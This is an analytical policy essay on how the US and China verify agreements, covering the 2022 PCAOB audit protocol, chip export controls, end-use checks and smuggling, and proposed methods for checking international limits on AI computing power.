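The threat remained after the protocol was signed. The PCAOB first sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022, to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They reviewed eight audits, a small sample drawn from the kinds that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They added one audit on the first day of field work because a firm had just disclosed something new. They asked for the documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end, to see whether Chinese officials would meet both deadlines. According to the PCAOB (2022), the officials withheld nothing, and every witness on the board's list testified.

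On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its findings against China. It could restore them if access deteriorated, without waiting for the next yearly review. Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, noted that the decision concerned only access, not the quality of the audits.

The inspection reports that the PCAOB published in May 2023 found serious defects in all four of the KPMG audits inspected and three of the four at PwC. That November the board fined PwC's firms in Hong Kong and mainland China a total of $7 million because staff had cheated on internal training tests, and it also penalized a smaller mainland firm. In March 2024 it punished three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm. The board had negotiated the protocol and wanted it to succeed, so its statement that access was complete is not fully independent evidence. But the inspectors found so many defects that the files had evidently not been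 cleaned up for them.

The arrangement was still running in late 2026. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, spent four days in China in October and watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai. He was the first head of the board to visit the mainland, according to the same article. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side did not intend to lower its standards in China and regarded continued full access as the key to cooperation. Logothetis also met the head of China's securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing.

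The United States may now be the less reliable side. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is 9.4 percent smaller than the year before, according to the SEC (2026), and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that it took fewer enforcement actions in 2025, under a new chair and board. Neither change was aimed at China, but the protocol depends on the PCAOB having inspectors to carry it out.

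Some US lawmakers also want to remove some Chinese companies from American markets whatever their auditors do. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott, both Republicans, asked the SEC to bar companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers seek curbs on Chinese companies trading in American markets*. They cited the 2020 law as one of the powers the SEC could use. If Washington expelled companies even after their auditors had opened their files, Beijing would lose its main reason to keep the files open.

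### The three agreements against the four tests

| Test | Hacking pledge, 2015 | Purchase targets, 2020 | Audit protocol, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the promise precise? | Only in part, since a breach depends on intent | Yes, in dollars | Yes, though the text is secret |
| Can a breach be seen in time? | Often late, and the accused can deny it | Yes, in monthly statistics | A refusal is obvious at once, a falsified file is not |
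| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Perhaps, while sanctions looked likely | No | Yes, for as long as Chinese companies want American investors |
| Does the arrangement survive a crisis? | No, by the American account of 2018 | The pandemic overwhelmed it | It survived the tariff war of 2025 |

The 2025 tariff war tested the audit protocol. American and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods briefly passed 100 percent that spring, and talk of delisting returned. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*, written during that dispute, says a ban is triggered after two years of blocked inspections, a period Congress had shortened in December 2022. China could have retaliated by shutting the inspectors out but did not. A war scare over Taiwan would be a much harder test, since investors might sell Chinese shares anyway, making the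 threat of delisting ineffective.

### Why the audit deal worked

The PCAOB asked for only three kinds of access, and an inspector could say on any given day whether she had them. The United States did not ask China to improve its companies or change its accounting rules. A promise of access also makes a breach easier to see, because outsiders notice immediately when inspectors are refused access but cannot easily tell whether a set of accounts is false.

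The inspectors knew which firms to visit because audit firms register with the PCAOB and every listed company has to name its auditor. An undeclared auditor would be useless to a company that wanted American investors.

The 2020 law set the penalty in advance and required the SEC to impose it. Under Phase One, by contrast, an American president had to decide to punish China, which would cost American importers money, and then take the blame. The law also kept the issue partly out of trade bargaining, because officials who wanted to overlook a Chinese refusal would have needed Congress to change the law or the PCAOB to certify access it did not have.

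China had its own reasons to want the audit deal. Delisting would have hurt Chinese companies and their shareholders, and foreign investors also benefit from honest audits. Chinese regulators have since penalized a PwC firm in China.

A little arithmetic shows how the last two conditions work together. Let S be what a government gains each year by keeping inspectors out, X the loss it suffers when the penalty falls, and d, as in the repeated game, the weight it puts on the future. At the deadline, refusing brings S in that year and in every later one, which adds up to S/(1−d), but costs X. Opening up brings neither. The government should therefore open up if

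X > S / (1−d).

With d at 0.9, the penalty has to be more than ten times the yearly value of secrecy. If delisting would have destroyed 5 percent of $1.5 trillion in share value, or $75 billion, Beijing should give way unless secrecy was worth more than $7.5 billion a year to it. The 5 percent is a guess. Companies could have moved their listings to Hong Kong, which limits the loss, and a government does not weigh its companies' losses dollar for dollar.

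The number of years before the penalty falls is not part of the condition and affects only when the government gives way. Secrecy carries no penalty until the deadline, so a calculating government would wait. China's behavior fits this fairly well. It refused for over a decade while nothing was at stake, then signed four months before the review that would have been decisive under the proposed two-year limit.

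### Which of these conditions AI shares

An AI agreement could make narrow demands, such as asking a company to show the safety tests it ran on a model before release, or its logs after an agent has broken into a foreign hospital. A company either meets such a demand or refuses it. A pledge to "develop AI responsibly" would be closer to the 2015 hacking pledge, which each side can claim to have kept. An agreement that forbade only "knowingly" releasing a dangerous system would also repeat a problem with the 2015 text, because the accuser would have to prove intent.

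AI inspectors would have more trouble knowing where to go. A developer that wants to hide a model does not need to register anywhere, and it may never sell its most dangerous system. The large data centers where companies train models are easier to find than the models.

Neither side faces an automatic penalty. Washington's most obvious threat would be to cut off advanced chips, but it already withholds the best ones, and a penalty already in force cannot deter, as Phase One showed with tariffs. It could promise to relax the controls in return for access and restore them if China refused, if Congress would tolerate that. China could make a comparable threat to stop exporting rare earths. But penalties on that scale would hurt both economies, so each government might doubt that the other would impose them over a refusal to open one laboratory.

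The closest equivalent to the audit deal would be a US law. Congress could bar Chinese AI models from the American market unless American testers could examine the developer's safety work. HeadTopics reported that the Trump administration is considering a milder rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. But a Chinese developer that earns most of its money at home would lose little by refusing inspection, and a ban would be hard to enforce because many Chinese models are free to download. The law would also apply only to companies with something to sell in the United States, so it would not cover the armed forces.

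Reciprocal inspections of AI companies would be harder still. The PCAOB can inspect Chinese auditors because Chinese companies want to raise money on American exchanges. China has no similar leverage over American AI companies, since most do little business there, and few would welcome Chinese inspectors. The US imposed the audit protocol as a condition of access to its markets, whereas Beijing would expect any limit on AI to bind both countries.

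### Accounts and laboratories

Financial audits may be a poor guide to AI inspections, because audit files reveal much less. Working papers describe what a company owns and owes. A foreign government could learn something useful from a state-owned oil company's working papers, but it could not use them to build an oil company. An AI laboratory's most valuable asset, however, is a file, and anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model. Even an inspector who copied nothing might remember a training method worth a great deal to competitors. In the condition above, S could therefore be many times larger for AI. If a government valued its secrecy at $50 billion a year, the penalty would have to exceed $500 billion.

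China's conduct on other inspections gives the objection some support. In August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing may have preferred to remove its most sensitive companies before opening the files of the rest. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP publicized another refusal in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects such sites because American regulators rely on the trial data. The committee campaigns for a tougher line on China, and one refusal proves little about a general policy. But one would expect China to refuse access to a hospital run by its armed forces, and much advanced AI work also has some military use.

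The audit case still partly weakens the objection, because some of what governments call too sensitive to show is a bargaining position. Chinese authorities had claimed for years that audit papers contained state secrets, but they gave up the claim for most companies once it became expensive. The protocol's rule on restricted data, which lets an inspector read a record without taking it away, also has a use in AI. Testers could question a model on the developer's own machines and leave with only the answers.

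Letting inspectors view data without copying it would not protect everything. The PCAOB can keep restricted data when it needs it to prove a violation, and an AI inspector would want the same right, because a government accused from an inspector's memory alone would deny the charge. Proof of an AI violation might be what the inspected side most wants to protect, such as a record showing that a model can break into hospital networks. Counts of chips and computing time would reveal much less.

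## Chip export controls and the checks behind them

The United States already limits how much computing power Chinese companies can buy, without needing Beijing's agreement. Its controls on AI chips are the closest thing the two countries have to a working limit on AI, although they restrain only China. Any negotiated limit would have to deal with the smugglers and shell companies that now evade the controls. American officials have also visited Chinese companies for more than two decades to check who was using exported goods, and those visits required Beijing's consent.

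### Which chips need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a license. It rates AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-center chip needs a license for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and so do some weaker chips with high performance for their size.

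Companies design chips to fit export limits. When the controls began in October 2022, they covered only powerful chips that also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the connection speed criterion a year later. A treaty limit on computing power would give companies the same incentive to design around it, and two governments would have to agree on each correction that BIS can make alone.

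The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will deny licenses for most chips above the limit. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X meet both conditions. The exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that China will get no more than half as many units as American customers do. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before export, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. The US government also takes 25 percent of the revenue, as JD Supra (2026) reported.

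Washington can enforce the chip controls alone, as it could for few other parts of AI, because the chips depend on American technology. Nvidia designs them in California, and factories in Taiwan make most of them with American tools. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology can need an American license too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips when it revised the controls in November. A factory that ignored the rule could lose access to American tools, which would cost it far more than Chinese orders bring in.

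### What Chinese companies can still get

Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that there had been a "paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips. His explanation leaves out that Beijing pursued this goal by holding its own companies back from ordering.

By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Few of the chips arrived, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August Nvidia disclosed that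 the Chinese government was restricting some purchases, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that chips made in China were taking over the market. H200 sales to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, in the days between Huang's resignation and his return. Applications are not firm orders, but their size suggests that buyers wanted many more chips than Beijing let in.

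Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in other countries, because the chips never entered China. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Tufts University professor Chris Miller cites estimates that such rentals supplied about a fifth of Chinese companies' AI computing power in 2026 and could have supplied a third in 2027. He calls the estimates credible but does not name their source.

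BIS closed much of this route on 16 November with a rule that took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know the center gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about the computing power of 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them to provide such access, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

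The policies on selling and renting chips fit together poorly. BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese companies to own, yet it wants a license when a foreign data center rents more than about 750 chips to them. This may be partly because a foreign data center can offer newer chips than the H200.

| Route to computing power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia's newest chips | BIS presumes refusal; Trump suggested allowing Blackwell, the generation after the H200, in two or three years |
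| Buying H200s | Legal with a license, but Beijing rations imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Renting chips abroad | Needs a license above 12 million TPP |
| Buying Chinese chips | Beyond American control in practice, but output is small |
| Smuggling | Illegal under American law; nobody has published a reliable volume |

### How chips reached China anyway

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, used to say that there was no evidence of the company's chips reaching China illegally. Representative Gregory Meeks says Huang conceded under oath on 1 December, in a closed interview with two congressional committees, that some had (Engadget, *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*). In one incident, people reportedly used hair dryers to remove Nvidia's labels. These accounts don't show how many chips got through, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much smuggling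 adds to China's supply.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it had smuggled some to China, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), and the inquiry was still open more than two years later. In November Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to the company. In repeated-game terms, detection and response were both slow.

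Licenses have not kept legally sold chips from blacklisted buyers either. Khaleej Times reported that a Chinese university with deep ties to the country's armed forces bought Nvidia H200 chips in October, although it was on a US blacklist. Nvidia's lawyer had earlier sent the proposed license conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which sent back edits, according to the same report. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits. The department defended consulting license applicants as longstanding practice.

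### Visits to Chinese buyers

Chips may one day report their own location, but for now checking where they ended up requires a visit. In an end-use check, an American official visits a buyer to confirm that it has the goods and uses them as the license requires. Most of the early checks in China, around 2000, were of high-performance computers, the predecessors of today's AI servers. The Commerce Department asks China's commerce ministry to arrange each visit, and the ministry may or may not do so.

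In October 2003 Kenneth Juster, who then ran BIS, warned that without further progress on checks his agency would be able to license fewer exports to certain Chinese companies (USINFO 2003). The following April the two ministries exchanged letters that set out procedures for visits and a way to discuss disputes. By October 2004, Juster said, the teams were visiting on the agreed schedule without resistance and had found no diversions (USINFO 2004). The threat had at least got the visits going, but scheduled visits give buyers time to hide diversions, so the clean record is weak evidence that there were none.

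The checks later became harder to carry out. In 2006 the two ministries still called full implementation "essential", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, recalled that the Chinese ministry routinely constrained the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for its checks on foreign companies. If a foreign government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS generally starts adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After 60 more days without a check, the company moves to the Entity List, which usually means it cannot buy them at all. The day it announced the deadlines, BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine, according to Akin Gump's *BIS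 Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. The 31 included YMTC, a large maker of memory chips.

The deadlines seem to have worked at first. A later law-firm note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, reports that BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after checking that they were genuine. In August 2023, officials from both countries discussed how to conduct the checks through a new group for exchanging enforcement information (Export Compliance Daily (2023)). There appears to be no public count of visits to Chinese buyers since then.

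This design resembles the law that opened Chinese audit files. In both cases, Beijing decides whether to let the inspectors in, but the penalty falls on a named company on a known date. Congress imposed the audit penalty, whereas BIS wrote its own deadlines and can waive them. The threat also works only on companies that still want American goods, and each tightening of the chip controls reduces the trade that inspectors can check and that companies risk losing.

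An official on a site visit can confirm that the right machines are there that day, but not who logged in remotely the week before or which model they trained. For H200s, the January rule relies mostly on the exporter's certificates, which BIS promises to confirm "using any methods it deems appropriate".

### China's counter-lever

China has responded to the chip controls by restricting materials that American industry needs. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States, in apparent retaliation for new chip rules, and tightened its reviews of graphite exports. In April 2025 it imposed controls on seven rare earths, and it widened them that October. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, later that month, Beijing suspended many of these measures for a year, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its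 ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The tariff truce and the pause on the wider rare-earth controls now run to 10 January 2027, and the pause on the mineral ban runs to 27 January. During the pauses, exporters still need Chinese licenses, and sales to the American armed forces remain forbidden. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says that China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, and that the mineral controls helped make Washington back down in 2025.

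Both levers weaken with use because the other side looks for another supplier. American officials urge allies to develop mineral sources outside China, much as Beijing pushes its companies toward Chinese chips. For the next few years, though, each country can hurt the other quickly, which has made both cautious. China's commerce ministry complained that the November chip rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Eight days after BIS announced the rule, Beijing still extended the suspension of its mineral export controls, but only by two months. The next day Washington announced a planned 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

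### Three kinds of coordination

Some people who call for coordination on chips mean that American allies should apply the same rules as Washington. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and whose full title includes the phrase "multilateral alignment". The administration is pursuing the same goal by putting pressure on other countries. Its November rule added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and included a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These measures are aimed at China but don't ask Beijing to do anything.

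The United States and China could also cooperate to keep dangerous models or chips away from others, such as terrorist groups. Washington and Moscow did something similar as founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has restricted nuclear exports since the 1970s. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have proposed an equivalent for AI. The nearest thing is Xi's remark in Washington about guarding together against misuse. Chinese companies publish many of their models. The November rule removed a Biden-era U.S. license requirement for exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That requirement had gone unused. A promise not to publish certain models would be unusually easy to check, because any violation would be public. Governments would find it much harder to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish.

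The third possibility is a bargain in which Washington eases its controls and China accepts limits on AI that outsiders can verify. Stanciuc writes that Beijing has pressed for talks on chip controls more consistently than on almost anything else, but has not publicly offered such limits in return. American officials have not publicly asked for them.

At the September talks in New York, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for negotiation. He does not seem to have explained why. One likely reason is that the government defends the controls as a matter of national security, and bargaining over them alongside tariffs and soybeans would make that defense less credible. Another is that both parties in Congress want stricter enforcement. The Treasury and the Commerce Department were also fighting over the controls, which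 made them hard to trade away.

### Controls as leverage

The US may have leverage because Chinese companies are short of computing power. Suppose they have 80 units at home and rent 20 abroad, which matches Miller's figure of a fifth. If the rented share had grown to a third while capacity at home stayed the same, they would have rented 40 units in 2027. Losing access to those units would cut their planned total from 120 to 80. Few other American concessions would be worth as much to them as restoring that access.

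In the repeated game from the opening section, with T=5, R=3, P=1 and d=0.9, a promise held through six periods of undetected cheating. Suppose that easing the controls is worth 1 more per period to China for as long as the deal lasts, whether it complies or cheats unseen. R becomes 4 and T becomes 6, so the condition is

d^k ≥ (6−4)/(6−1) = 0.4,

and the promise holds through eight periods. But if the reward is a shipment of chips, a violator keeps them after the deal collapses. P then rises to 2, the right-hand side returns to 0.5, and the promise is back to six periods. Chips wear out, so the truth lies between the two, but a reward that Washington can take back clearly does more than one it cannot.

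Rented computing is a reward that Washington could withdraw, because a data center can shut out a customer within hours. Some analysts, Miller notes, argued for leaving overseas rentals open for this reason, but the administration did little to use them as leverage before restricting them. BIS reviews licenses under the new rule case by case, so Washington could still offer rentals in exchange for concessions. But Beijing already limits purchases of H200 chips, which China could at least keep, so it would hardly want its leading companies to depend on machines that an American official can cut off.

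The United States has also weakened its bargaining position by suggesting that the restrictions could lapse. Trump told Fox News in November that the United States could allow Blackwell sales once the chips were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China has little reason to accept inspections in return for something it may get by waiting. China might also doubt that an easing would last, since a Congress with more Democrats, who favor strict chip controls, takes office in January 2027.

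### Controls as a cause of distrust

Beijing has complained that the controls undercut the talks, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, both leaders promised more cooperation on AI, and China's account of the meeting did not mention the chip rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing blames divisions within the administration and sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

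Distrust would probably damage an agreement on verified limits more than it would damage talks. Inspectors would learn how much computing power China has and where it is, and American officials would want that information before drafting the next restriction. Beijing could reasonably fear that the US would use its disclosures against it, and a promise not to do so would be very hard to check.

### Controls as a spur to Chinese chips

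Huang argues that export bans push Chinese companies to build rivals to Nvidia, while sales keep them dependent on American technology. He has an obvious interest in those sales and has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Amodei answers that China is determined to develop its own chips whatever Washington does, and that selling it American chips only helps it in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions.

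The H200 episode favors Amodei's view. If American bans were the main thing driving Beijing toward its own chips, relaxing one should have eased the pressure to replace Nvidia, but Beijing rationed the H200. Huang could reply that the first controls did the damage in 2022 by convincing Chinese leaders not to rely on foreign suppliers, and that a single relaxation four years later cannot test that claim.

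China still produces few AI chips. Miller expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, because it cannot buy the best chipmaking tools, including those made by the Dutch company ASML. He gives no source for the figure, and other Chinese companies make AI chips too. If the figure is right, Huawei would need to increase its output 25-fold to match Nvidia's 2027 level. That would take between four and five years if it doubled production every year, and Nvidia would have advanced further by then.

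A limit on AI computing power would be easier to verify before Chinese factories can supply enough chips for a frontier model on their own. Until then, American sales records and customs data give outsiders a rough idea of how much computing power China has. After that, only China could provide that information, and a limit would depend much more on inspections inside the country. Each year of delay therefore makes a verified limit harder to reach.

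### The controls, the visits and the truce under the four tests

The controls are precise about chip counts but vague when they depend on what a seller knows about a customer's owners. The 60-day deadlines for visits are clearer than anything in the AI incident channel. The truce has clear dates, but the two governments disagree about whether the November chip rule broke the understandings behind the truce.

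A refused visit is obvious within 60 days and a blocked mineral shipment within days, but smuggling can go unproven for years, as it has with Megaspeed.

Nvidia or a Taiwanese factory would lose far more than it gained by breaking the rules. A shell company has much less to lose, because its owners can start another. The Chinese government faces no penalty for smuggling, and it breaks no promise by tolerating it because it never agreed to the controls. A country that breaks the truce does face a penalty, because the other can restore its restrictions almost at once.

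In a confrontation over Taiwan, Washington would probably tighten the controls, while Beijing would probably stop the visits and let the truce lapse. The controls would last because they do not require China's cooperation. For the same reason, they offer China nothing in return, not even a way to count the chips in American data centers.

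## Disclosing and checking the computing power used for AI

If the two countries agreed to a binding limit on AI, each would need to check how much computing power the other uses, and for what. Researchers have been designing ways to do this since 2023. Several groups think governments could check large, declared data centers within a few years if they invested in the equipment. These groups are much less confident that one government could find a data center the other hides.

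### Why researchers start with chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. An employee can copy data and algorithms in minutes, but chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them at once, and only a few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

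*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system, which later studies build on, to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. The system would keep developers' models and data private and leave consumer devices alone. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) turned the idea into a draft treaty, using principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

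Computing power is only an indirect measure of how dangerous an AI model is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that even if inspectors could prove that a model's training stayed under a set limit on operations, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the actual risk.

### What two governments could promise

Four kinds of promise come up most often:

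- Each government declares its large data centers and the number of chips in them.
- Each gives notice before a developer starts a training run above an agreed size, much as Washington and Moscow announce missile launches.
- Developers test powerful models for agreed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before releasing them.
- Neither country trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power.

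Baker and colleagues argue that to check compliance with most such rules, inspectors must first establish which models, data and code a developer really used, and can then run whatever test the rule requires. Checking a declaration of data centers takes much less work, because inspectors only have to count chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for a cap, four of which specify a limit on total training operations. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

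### How long a training run takes

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a unit. On 100,000 chips a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / (100,000 × 4×10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Fewer chips take proportionally longer.

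| Number of chips | 10^26 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 289 days |

The lower the cap, the smaller the hidden data center inspectors have to find. A secret site with 1,000 chips could break a cap of 10^24 operations in a month, but it hardly matters if the cap is 10^26.

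The strictest proposal deals with this by forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would also ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval for anything above 10^22. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22, so the 16-chip limit would do much more to prevent banned training than unapproved training.

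### Counting chips from sales records

If inspectors know how many chips factories have made and who bought them, they can compare the total with what each government declares. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used public information to match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips in one place could complete a 10^26 run in three days, but these chips are almost certainly scattered among many owners.

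Sales records are weaker evidence once chips are resold. Nvidia sells partly through distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low, because sellers can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership. They think such checks would catch only violators of low to moderate sophistication.

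American records also don't cover chips China makes for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production tracking good enough for now, since only a handful of factories can make advanced chips. But tracking Huawei's output would require Chinese factory records or foreign inspectors in Chinese factories. Only three of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include factory inspections.

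### Satellites and electricity

Large data centers can be recognized from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look odd on a building of some 2,000 square meters. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

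Koopmanschap and Barten rely here on one open-source program that finds data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are also unlikely to show whether a data center runs AI or ordinary business software.

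Based on the training times above, a government that kept a secret site just under the 10-megawatt limit to avoid satellite detection would need more than nine months for a training run of 10^26 operations, but only three days for one of 10^24. Satellites therefore help enforce a high cap but do little to enforce a low one. More efficient chips will also let smaller sites do the same work. If a new generation did three times as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site could finish the larger run in about 96 days.

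Electricity records could reveal large data centers, which draw steady power day and night. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check. But cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern of electricity use, and the United States alone has at least 137. Inspectors would also need the utilities' cooperation. In China the state owns the main grid companies, so the government under inspection could alter the records before handing them over.

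All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, perhaps underground or inside a factory. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered the seabed, where the Chinese company Highlander already runs small commercial data centers off Hainan. They found that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s would be manageable under water, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run broke down about once every three hours, and many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. An underwater site would be easiest to spot during construction, because few shipyards can build the steel vessels and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine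 cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely hide a data center on land.

### What an inspector can establish

Inspectors on site can count chips, read serial numbers and examine what a sample of machines is doing. Suppose a developer misuses 1 percent of the chips at a declared site, and inspectors check 300 chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one misused chip is

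1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The number of chips at the site barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the developer misuses only 0.1 percent of the chips, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same confidence. They also need about twice as many checks if they recognize misuse only half the time, which is realistic because a forbidden program can look much like a permitted one.

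One percent of a 100,000-chip site is 1,000 chips. These would take eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so a sample of 300 chips is more than enough to check compliance with a high cap. But the same 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations between two monthly visits.

Random sampling works only if the inspectors choose the chips and the site cannot prepare. Otherwise, the site can show them fakes, as prosecutors allege in a 2026 US indictment. They say three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro illegally sent equipment to China and set up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, for the inspection. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work, and that chips be identified by a secret key built into each one, because stickers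 are easy to copy.

Auditors could also use cheaper substitutes for a visit. They could direct a live video tour and ask staff to do unexpected things, which would make the video harder to fake. They could also pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to deliver those chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would confirm where the chips had been but not what they had computed. The embassy check suits American export controls better than a US-China treaty, because Beijing would want the same right over chips in Virginia.

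Inspecting every declared chip would reveal nothing about undeclared sites. In Iraq, the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After that failure, the agency began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what AI inspectors could borrow from each of the agency's tools.

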